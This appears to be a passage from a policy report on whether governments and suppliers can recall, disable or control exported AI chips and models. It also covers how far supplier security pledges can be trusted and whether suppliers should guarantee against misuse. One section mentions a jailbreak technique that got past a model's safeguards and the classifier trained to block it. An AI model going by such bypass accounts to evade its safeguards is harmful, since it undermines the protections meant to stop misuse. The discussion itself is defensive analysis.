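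A company that buys chips with borrowed money often pledges them as security, and the lender can repossess them if the company stops paying. A seller who has received the full price has no similar claim unless the contract creates one, such as a right to buy the chips back if the owner rents them to a forbidden customer. The seller would usually need a local court to enforce that right.

A treaty right of return binds the buyer's government, which must use its own powers to take the goods from whoever holds them. No published agreement on AI chips includes such a right, though most of the American terms for the UAE and Saudi Arabia remain secret.

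Revoking an export license blocks shipments that have not yet left the country. In May 2024, BIS revoked licenses that had let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei. Huawei could no longer buy their chips under those licenses, but the laptops and phones it had already built kept working.

A supplier can also withdraw updates, spare parts and repairs. American export law forbids anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally. But a chip without support runs until it breaks, and someone else may repair it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms specialized in fixing restricted Nvidia chips.

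Remote disabling is the only one of these powers that works without the holder's cooperation. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced lithography machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Nvidia says its chips have no such feature.

| Power | AI chips | Hosted models | Weights the customer holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractual repossession | Lenders often have it; sellers need a special clause | Nothing to repossess | A contract can require deletion |
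| Treaty right of return | None published | None published | None published |
| Revoking a license | Stops later shipments only | The government can restrict access by letter | No list entry to license under |
| Withdrawing updates and service | Yes, but the chip keeps running | Yes, and use ends at once | Yes, but the model keeps running |
| Remote disabling | No, according to Nvidia | Yes | No, unless the weights are encrypted |

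Anthropic used its power over hosted models in June 2026, when it shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.

### The nuclear right of return

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to have a cooperation agreement with a country before American companies can export reactors, critical reactor parts or fuel to it. The agreement must give the United States "the right to require the return of any nuclear materials and equipment" transferred under it (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*). The right also covers special nuclear material, roughly plutonium and enriched uranium, that the partner produces with those goods.

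The statute requires the recall clause to apply in only two cases: if the partner detonates a nuclear explosive device, or if it terminates or abrogates a safeguards agreement. Safeguards are the inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Cooperation agreements with recognized nuclear-weapon states do not need the clause.

Agreements can go further than the statute. *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith 2023) lists seven triggers in the terms American partners accept. They include poor physical protection, unapproved enrichment and any military use, even one unrelated to bombs. Most people would also want a military-use trigger for AI chips.

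India negotiated a much weaker version of this right. Under its agreement, a government that wants its goods back must first hold consultations that give special weight to keeping the other side's reactors running. It must also pay fair market value and the costs of removal. The Carnegie Endowment found that the agreement names no circumstances that trigger the right, and that Washington can apparently invoke it only during the one-year notice period before termination. Nicholas Burns, who negotiated for the United States, said of the right, "it is a choice; it is not automatic".

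There seems to be no public record of Washington formally invoking the right. The closest cases involve Taiwan, which depended on American protection. In the 1970s, after inspectors found suspicious work there, the United States demanded the return of a small amount of plutonium it had supplied (covered in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*). In January 1988, a Taiwanese scientist who had been informing on the nuclear program fled with American help. Taiwan then gave up some equipment and its heavy water, which some reactors use to sustain their reaction, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* lists a June 1988 State Department document on the transfer of heavy water from Taiwan to the United States.

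The United States obtained these returns through pressure, which worked because it was Taiwan's protector. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) contrasts Taiwan with India and Pakistan, whose nuclear programs Washington lacked the power to redirect. Even so, Taiwan's premier complained of treatment that "few other countries would tolerate". India tested a nuclear device in 1974, before the statute required a right of return, and the United States took a few years to halt nuclear exports to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

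Highsmith, who spent 28 years on nonproliferation law at the State Department, thinks the United States might never exercise the right against an ally. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, so shipping it home would probably be too complicated, and a president might decline to ask even for unused material. The material also needs somewhere to go. In 2011 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that 12,400 of the roughly 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium the United States had exported were not eligible for return. Attempts to make the right more general have not succeeded. Ford notes that a 2009 UN Security Council resolution "encouraged" suppliers to secure the return of their goods from states that leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but did not oblige them to.

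The precedent is also narrower than supporters of a recall right for chips might hope. Nuclear-related dual-use items, such as machine tools that can shape centrifuge parts, go through the Commerce Department and need no cooperation agreement, as Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*. American law therefore requires a right of return for reactors and their fuel, which have few buyers, usually under close government supervision, but not for many dual-use goods that could help build a bomb.

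### Chips that stop without a license

The technical proposals try to avoid the problem of physically taking goods back. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, describes "offline licensing", under which a chip needs a renewable license to keep working at full speed. One version would work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a protected module into the chip, with an identity of its own and a key for checking signatures.
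2. The owner receives a signed license file that allows that chip a certain amount of computation.
3. The module counts the work the chip does.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new file.

The owner can carry the license file to the data center on a memory stick, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. To disable the chip, the issuer declines to issue the next license and doesn't need to send a shutdown command.

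The allowance determines how much the holder can do after a breach. Suppose an owner loses the right to renewal just after loading a license that covers 90 days of heavy use. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s could still perform

1,000 × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 operations

That is nearly as much computation as DeepSeek used to train V3. A two-week license would cut the total by more than five-sixths, but a strike, cyberattack or lost file at the issuer could then stop an honest hospital's computers within days.

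Burga also proposes limits on linking chips together. A manufacturer could sell chips in fixed sets that exchange data quickly with each other but slowly with chips outside the set. An owner could run finished models on many separate sets but would find it hard to train a large model across them. Engineers could learn to work around this limit, as they did with the 2022 control on link speed.

Burga's proposal would reward chip security features without requiring them. He would have cut the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception from 1,700 H100s a year to about 200 in places where he suspected smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore, but kept the old limit for chips that BIS certified as secure. A certified chip would need location verification or a way to throttle forbidden uses, and someone who defeated the protection on one chip would have to spend time or money again to defeat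 it on the next.

BIS has since repealed the exception that Burga wanted to amend, but the incentive could work with other licenses. He concedes that some of the mechanisms may need years of research and that a determined government could probably defeat them, so he would not use them to justify sales to China or Russia. Nvidia's experience with gaming cards suggests he is right to be cautious. In 2021 it sold cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners had software that restored full speed. A protected hardware module should be harder to defeat, but a state would also put in far more effort than the miners did.

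### Nvidia's objection and China's summons

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, said it had summoned Nvidia over the H20, shortly after the US government reopened sales of the chip. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", according to *Nvidia warns of disaster if it has to put kill switches*. Nvidia denied this. The regulator published no technical evidence, and the Chinese government had a separate reason to discourage purchases because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips.

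The accusation had some basis in American politics. The first version of the Chip Security Act, from May 2025, left open the possibility of remote kill switches later, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

A few days after the summons, Nvidia set out its position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber argues that any built-in way to disable a chip is a vulnerability, because whoever discovers or steals it can use it too. Nvidia's processors run in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so the damage could be severe. He cites the Clipper Chip, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, by contrast, governments and companies worked together to remove them. Reber also rejects the comparison with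 remotely wiping a phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature, and he likens a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

Reber's argument is strong against a secret command that any chip will obey, but weaker against expiring licenses. A manufacturer could disclose the licenses before the sale, publish their design and confine them to data center chips, which would leave out cars and most medical machines. Nvidia already sells software that lets virtual machines share a chip and that slows down if it cannot obtain a license.

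A thief with the key to a kill switch could shut down other people's chips, whereas one with the key that signs licenses could keep smuggled chips running, which would defeat the control but not harm anyone's data center. Reber is still right about single points of failure, because an attacker who disabled the license issuer for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it. Long licenses and several independent issuers would reduce that danger, though long licenses would also give violators more time to use their chips.

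None of this reassures a buyer who distrusts the issuer. A foreign hospital may believe the mechanism is secure and still worry that the US government will refuse a renewal during a trade dispute.

### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft's standard terms forbid that use. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry.

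Microsoft examined its own accounts, documents and emails without reading the unit's files. It found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. The company was able to end one use and leave the customer's other services in place, including cybersecurity work for Israel.

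Microsoft cut off access 50 days after the article, but the unit, known as Unit 8200, appears to have moved the surveillance data out of the Netherlands within days of the article's publication. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

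Microsoft could therefore stop its services from contributing to the surveillance, but could not undo what they had already made possible. It acted under its contract, without a government order or treaty. A company that had sold the same unit servers could have withdrawn much less.

### The argument for a recall right

A recall right over AI chips, whether it works by returning them or disabling them, is worth having if four things are true:

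1. Suppliers or governments can detect misuse.
2. They can then get the chips back or stop them from working.
3. The prospect of losing the chips deters misuse.
4. Buyers will accept the condition.

**Detecting misuse.** Seismometers around the world detect a nuclear explosion, and a state that ends safeguards usually announces it, but there is no such sign when a buyer switches a chip from translation to targeting. Microsoft sold the service and ran the servers, yet it learned what was happening from a newspaper. Nuclear suppliers have also struggled to monitor for less obvious breaches. GAO counted only 55 American security visits to foreign sites from 1994 through 2010, and the countries visited met international guidelines about half the time.

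A recall clause can avoid some of this difficulty by relying on events that outsiders can observe, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, the disappearance of a large share of the chips from location checks, or a takeover by a company from a restricted country. These triggers would miss a careful operator who rents openly to a front company. They would also catch some innocent operators, such as a data center whose internet connection failed, so the owner should have time to explain before losing anything.

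Recalled chips would be much easier to ship than used reactor fuel. At eight to a server, 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes, which a few cargo planes could carry. But if the host government refuses to hand them over, the supplier has only a legal claim. Expiring licenses would not depend on the host government, but no maker has put them into its leading AI chips for this purpose, and they would not cover chips already abroad.

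**Deterrence.** Without a recall right, a buyer that breaks its promise mostly loses future supply, which hardly matters if it has all the chips it wants. Recall adds the value of the chips to the loss:

G < p × (L + r × V)

As before, G is the gain from cheating, p the chance that the supplier finds out and acts, and L the value of future supply. V is the value of the chips, and r is the chance that a recall succeeds.

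Suppose an operator owns 10,000 H100s worth $350 million, needs no more chips, and could earn $100 million by breaking its security promise. Without a recall right, nothing restrains it. If recalls succeed half the time, the operator will keep its promise only when the chance of an attempted recall is above 57 percent. If recalls always succeed, that threshold falls to 29 percent. Once the chips have lost three-quarters of their value, however, even a recall that was certain to happen and succeed would cost the operator less than it could gain by cheating.

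The Indian terms would weaken the threat further, because a buyer paid market value would lose the use of its chips but not the money they were worth. The threat also depends on a government being willing to carry it out. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American law imposed sweeping sanctions that the president had no power to waive. Highsmith recounts that over the next six months Congress passed a series of laws allowing waivers. The sanctions still hurt foreign investment in both countries for much longer. A recall right that a president may quietly ignore would deter less than sanctions that take effect automatically.

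More than 20 countries have signed nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, which shows that governments will sometimes accept strict conditions for technology they want. They tend to do so when the triggers are clear and the supplier offers something scarce. India, however, had enough bargaining power to weaken the clause. For chips, Burga's approach of letting buyers purchase more if they accept security features is more promising than a universal requirement, because buyers that dislike the features can decline them.

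Recall rights have become harder for foreign governments to accept. In March 2025, European politicians asked whether the United States could disable the F-35 fighters their countries had bought. The Pentagon denied that the planes had a kill switch, but their owners still depend on American software and parts. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models cut off users in allied countries that had broken no promise. A foreign government could reasonably expect a recall right to be used beyond its stated purpose, and it would want an outside body to confirm any breach.

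The conditions are hardest to satisfy together. Compensation at free-market value and long licenses make buyers more willing to sign, but they also reduce what buyers lose by cheating. The best prospects are large new data centers in countries that want more chips than they could otherwise get, because the supplier can write observable triggers into the first contract and has future sales to offer.

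### A data center in Germany

Suppose a German company owns 10,000 H100s and secretly rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer, well above the threshold in the November 2026 rule. BIS can fine the company and block its future purchases, but a German court will not order it to surrender the chips at an American agency's request. A buy-back clause in the sales contract would give Nvidia a better claim, although other creditors might contest it if the company went bankrupt.

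Disabling all 10,000 chips would also cut off the customers who rent the other 8,000. Ending the Chinese developer's contract, as Microsoft ended specific subscriptions, would stop the misuse with far less damage. The German government could order this if German law allowed it. Recall makes sense here only if the company refuses to end the rental or repeats the offense. If the American government recalled chips from an ally over a first offense, other allies would probably buy elsewhere.

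### A government that changes sides

In March 1975, the United States tried to recover nuclear material from a research reactor it had supplied to South Vietnam. Two American engineers flew to Dalat to empty the reactor as North Vietnamese forces approached. They removed the fuel hours before the city fell, but they took a container of polonium by mistake and left behind 80 grams of plutonium, about a hundredth of the amount needed for a crude bomb. Researchers discovered the error in 1979, but the US government did not raise it with Vietnam until after an official came across the records in 1996, according to The Seattle Times' *U.S. Lost Plutonium In Vietnam* (1997).

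The engineers succeeded as far as they did because a friendly government still held the site and the cargo was small. Data centers with 100,000 H100s would contain about 1,600 tonnes of equipment, and a hostile government that took them over would have no reason to honor a treaty right of return. Withdrawing service would work slowly, as it did with Iran's F-14s.

Expiring licenses are most useful in this case, but only if they are short. With a 90-day allowance, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled models. The allowance would have to run out in less than 29 days to keep them below that threshold. A government holding the chips could also have its engineers try to remove the license module. They might fail, or need a year, and by then the chips would be worth less.

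### Weights that someone has copied

The nuclear right of return covers material that the partner made with American equipment. The equivalent for chips would be the models that a customer trained on them. Returning plutonium reduces the partner's stock, but a customer can return a model's weights and keep a perfect copy. A contract can require the customer to delete the weights and certify the deletion, though the supplier cannot check every drive.

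A developer that wants to keep some control over a model cannot release the weights as an ordinary file. It can run the model on its own servers, or deliver the weights in encrypted form to chips that unlock them in protected memory only after a check confirms that the chips' firmware is intact. With encrypted delivery, the developer can refuse to supply the key the next time the system starts. Nvidia's H100 and later chips have a mode that supports this. The developer loses this control once anyone extracts the unencrypted weights.

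## What suppliers promise about security

A government that cannot recall a chip or a copied model must rely partly on the company that supplied it. Buyers rely on the same company not to spy on them or cut them off, and everyone else relies on it to keep dangerous models from being stolen. Suppliers make promises to all three groups, and keeping one can make another harder to keep.

| Promise to | What the supplier promises | Example |
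| --- | --- | --- |
| Home government | To follow export rules and monitor where products go | Nvidia will make some foreign cloud companies use its tracking tool |
| Buyers | Not to hide controls in the product | Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches or backdoors |
| Buyers | To keep supplying them | Microsoft will contest in court any order to cut off European governments |
| The public | To protect weights from theft and block misuse | Anthropic will keep at least its current protections against both |

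A security pledge is useful if people can agree on what would break it, someone outside the company can check whether it is being kept, and someone can enforce it. The consequences of a breach also matter, because a company may lose less by breaking its pledge than by keeping it.

### Nvidia's commitments of November 30, 2026

Nvidia announced its commitments a day before Jensen Huang answered questions from three House committees about chips that had reached China. The most concrete commitment concerns "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power. Neoclouds based outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, to confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to the statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Nvidia will also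 keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

Other commitments concern Nvidia's own management. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* lists a new chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board, and a vice president whose team will assess the security risks of products, services and customers. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang. Nvidia was still considering outside candidates for the compliance job.

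Nvidia also said it was applying the November rule on remote access worldwide and supported legislation to authorize it. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* calls the announcement a major policy shift, because Huang had long lobbied for light controls on sales to China.

The tracking requirement is fairly specific because it names a tool and a type of customer. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Press accounts also don't give a start date or specify whether the requirement covers chips already installed. It is unclear whether a Malaysian phone company that rents out 5,000 chips as a sideline counts as a neocloud.

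Nvidia may also have no contract with the company it wants to track. It sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centers. The requirement would reach a startup in Bangkok only if it were in the manufacturer's contract and the manufacturer enforced it, but in the Super Micro case, prosecutors charged the manufacturer's co-founder.

Nvidia can refuse to sell to a neocloud that won't cooperate, but Megaspeed had already imported a huge number of chips by the time Nvidia refused to sell to it.

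The promise to apply the remote access rule adds little, since the rule already covers data centers everywhere outside the United States. Nvidia's support for legislation could matter more, because BIS's authority for the rule is open to challenge and Nvidia would find it awkward to sue over a rule it had endorsed. But outsiders cannot easily check what Nvidia's lobbyists say in private. The press accounts also don't mention Nvidia endorsing the Chip Security Act, which would make the promised tracking a legal duty.

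All of these commitments came in a press release. BIS cannot fine Nvidia for dropping one unless the same conduct also breaks export law. BIS could make the tracking requirement and the site checks legally enforceable by writing them into Nvidia's export licenses.

### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026)). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, as Transformer reported. His admission makes Nvidia's monitoring promises more credible, because a company that denies a problem has little reason to look for it.

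Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed export law and had never knowingly diverted chips. He said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data center sets them up, and that Nvidia would depend on site visits until then.

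The hearings also raised doubts about who had been responsible for compliance. Lawmakers said Huang had told them it was Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, but Teter told them that someone else was in charge. The new compliance officer should end that confusion. Having the officer report to the board as well as to Huang is a sensible safeguard, because Huang acknowledged that he had not told the board about a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

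In the opening statement, Huang promised to share information with the government and cooperate with any official investigation of Megaspeed, but said no company could stop smuggling alone (Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*). Congress can check a promise of cooperation by asking investigators what they received. Lying to Congress is a crime, so false testimony is riskier than a broken promise in a press release. But prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone lied about what they believed.

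In June, Huang had given shareholders a different assurance, that smugglers cannot get support or repairs from Nvidia and that data centers built with diverted chips will fail (The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026)). Nvidia can withhold its own support, but it cannot promise that these data centers will fail, because independent shops in China repair restricted chips.

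### The terms on which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned

Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's two models on June 30, 2026, 18 days after imposing them. Lutnick's letter listed three promises by the company, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to look for security risks and address them
- to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
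- to report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It promised to let government partners test a model and its safeguards before release if the model materially advances abilities relevant to national security. It said it would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

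Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, to stop the technique in Amazon's report. It says the filter blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the information that gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these then go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

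Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Lutnick wrote that exporting either model no longer required a license (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), but in July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, according to The National Law Review. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones. It had always restricted Mythos to selected partners, but officials now seemed to influence the selection even without a license requirement.

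Commerce's testing office can check some of these commitments. It tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The public can check much less because the specific terms remain undisclosed, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). A commitment to "address security risks" could therefore mean fixing a flaw within an hour or within a month.

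Enforcement is one-sided. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic could therefore keep every promise and still lose access to its foreign customers. Spencer Fane adds that the letter contains no criteria for a new order and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. In September, Lutnick said Anthropic had "done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)), which shows that he decides what counts as compliance.

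Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that could make the terms more precise. It would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it aids, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work. That measure resembles the incremental-risk test Hoefer describes. But the government has not publicly committed to using the scale, so a low score would not protect a company from another letter.

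### Protecting weights from theft

Safeguards like Anthropic's new filter do not bind a thief who has the weights, which is why Google DeepMind (2025) considers protecting them especially important. In 2024 the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
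| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

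RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. SL5 is the level meant to stop attackers such as a Chinese intelligence agency that made stealing a model a priority, so the companies' promises don't cover the attacker that export officials worry about most.

Anthropic promises in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, a package of filters, access rules and security controls. In its plans for that package, the company said that it would require more than one person to authorize access to weights and would plant fake weights to detect intruders. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026), such as an engineer recruited by a foreign government.

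Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security of roughly SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone. Until February 2026, the company had promised to pause if it lacked the required protections, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

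Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. It sets a new security level for dangerous misuse, "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups to RAND's SL2. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this an improvement but says the framework still depends on the company's own judgment. The 2025 version reserved SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

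The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" capability level. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic makes its strictest commitments depend on competitors because, it argues, if careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace. This argument has some force for security too, since a thief who wants a certain capability needs to steal only from the least protected company that has it. SL4 at one developer therefore achieves little if an equally capable rival stays at SL2. But this is a better argument for a common legal minimum than for letting each company wait for the others.

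Outsiders can hardly check these pledges, because publishing a company's defenses in detail would help attackers. A theft may also go unnoticed, so even the company might not know its protections had failed. Anthropic plans outside review of some of its risk reports, which should help if the reviewers can examine the security controls themselves. In 2024 it admitted several minor lapses under its own policy, including an evaluation finished three days late. Such admissions are encouraging, but they depend on the company's willingness to make them.

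The law now provides some enforcement. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. A violation can cost up to $1 million. That is small compared with the price of training a frontier model, but a company publicly found to have broken its own policy might also lose government contracts. Companies can change their policies if they publish and explain the changes. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some of the revisions made the policy clearer or stricter, but a buyer or a government cannot rely on a particular term for long.

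### Promises to buyers

Nvidia's assurance that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025) is specific, and researchers can partly test it by examining chips and firmware, though they cannot prove that nothing is hidden. If someone found a backdoor, Nvidia could lose far more in foreign sales than any court would award. Compulsory tracking doesn't break the promise, because Nvidia has announced the tracking tool and it cannot switch a chip off. But a foreign cloud company that bought chips partly because monitoring was optional must now accept it to keep buying.

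Foreign customers have become more worried about continued supply since June. At the G7 summit in Evian on June 17, five days after the order against Anthropic, French President Emmanuel Macron warned about what would happen if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He argued that this would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products. He said it was good that American officials took the dangers of frontier models seriously, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*.

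Microsoft has made the most developed promise to maintain supply. In its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, it promises to "promptly and vigorously contest" in court any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, according to *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026). Microsoft added this commitment to its standard data protection terms in September 2025. The commitment covers national and regional governments in the EU, Britain and several other countries, but not private companies.

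Microsoft's pledge is more enforceable than anything Nvidia announced in November, because the ministry could sue for breach of contract if Microsoft did nothing. The ministry could easily see whether Microsoft had filed a lawsuit, but proving that the company had not fought vigorously would be harder.

Model developers have offered much less. In its June 30 announcement, Anthropic did not promise users notice, compensation or continued access if a similar order suspended service again. Mondaq notes that the company had chosen to cooperate with the government instead of challenging the order in court. That was probably the faster way to restore service, but Microsoft promises to do the opposite. During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners.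 Americans would then be less likely to lose access, but officials might also find it easier to order a shutdown.

### Whether a company can promise supply

No American company can credibly promise to keep serving foreign customers after the US government forbids it. Its managers could go to prison for keeping the promise, and most contracts excuse a supplier from obligations that its government prohibits it from meeting.

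A company can promise to challenge an order in court, but it normally has to obey the order until the court rules. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a court blocked parts of the action 27 days later, on March 26. The whole June suspension was shorter than that, and export orders are harder to challenge because judicial review is limited. A lawsuit is more useful against a cutoff that lasts for years.

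Local copies offer better protection. Microsoft said in 2025 that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them in an emergency. The copies have to be in Switzerland beforehand, because an American order could forbid sending them later. A partner could then keep the service running, at least until it needed updates or new hardware. One of Microsoft's descriptions limits the arrangement to suspensions ordered by a court. Read literally, that would exclude a suspension caused by a letter from the Commerce Secretary like the one Anthropic received.

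The same method is riskier for frontier models. Washington could order a developer to withhold the key to a copy of the weights in Munich, so the copy would keep working after such an order only if the local partner had full control of it. Each copy gives thieves another target, and the partner's security might be weaker than the developer's. This makes it hard for a developer that has publicly promised to guard its weights to promise a foreign government a copy. Open-weight models avoid this conflict because their developers have already given up control of the weights.

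Developers could at least promise compensation and prompt notice. Spencer Fane recommends contracts that reduce fees during a government-ordered suspension, help the customer move to another model, and eventually let it end the contract. The supplier would also have to tell customers promptly about any export order. These terms are easy to specify and courts can enforce them, but they would cover only part of the loss. A customer that paid $1 million a month and got a full refund for 18 days would recover about $600,000, even if the interruption had made it lose a much larger contract with one of its own clients.

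Macron was therefore right to take the complaint to the summit, where the leaders and company executives explored giving allies access to the best models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026)). The US government could make such an arrangement reliable by publishing its grounds for a cutoff and promising allied customers notice and a hearing, except in an emergency. In his letter of June 30, Lutnick offered them neither notice nor a hearing.

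## Whether suppliers should guarantee against later misuse

Nvidia and Anthropic promise to take steps such as visiting sites, testing models and reporting abuse. Their promises don't cover what happens if a company takes these steps and someone still uses its product to cause harm. A security guarantee would cover this, because the guarantor accepts a duty to prevent the harm, respond to it or compensate the victims.

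### What a guarantee adds to a pledge

Suppose Nvidia pledges good practice and inspects every foreign cloud company it supplies, but an army still gets 1,000 of its chips. Nvidia has kept its pledge. If it had guaranteed against misuse, it would owe something anyway, because a guarantee depends on the outcome, not on effort. The accord that the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is also a pledge. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with measures such as internal and external safety audits. A company could pass every audit and owe nothing to a hospital that someone used its model to attack.

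A usable guarantee specifies which harm it covers, who can claim, what the guarantor must do, how much that can cost and when the duty ends. A promise to pay a victims' fund $35,000 for every H100 that reaches a restricted country within five years of sale would be much clearer than "Nvidia will answer for misuse of its chips", which specifies almost none of these terms.

| Duty | What a company could guarantee | What a state could guarantee |
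| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent | To block a forbidden use of a hosted model | To stop exports that would endanger a named country |
| Answer | To cut off the user and help repair the damage | To impose sanctions or help defend the victim |
| Compensate | To pay from its own funds or insurance | To pay from its treasury |

Victims can sue a company, though a large enough judgment may bankrupt it. States are generally immune from suit in other countries' courts, so a state's guarantee lasts only as long as its government chooses to honor it. But only a state can impose sanctions or send air defenses. The "security guarantees" in the March 2026 draft rule on chips would have come from buyers' governments, so they would not have protected anyone harmed by a supplier's exports.

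### The argument and its weak points

The argument for guarantees is that suppliers profit from the sales that make misuse possible, can foresee that misuse, and can reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else. The people who get hurt never agreed to the risk. If suppliers were held responsible for the harm, they would be more careful.

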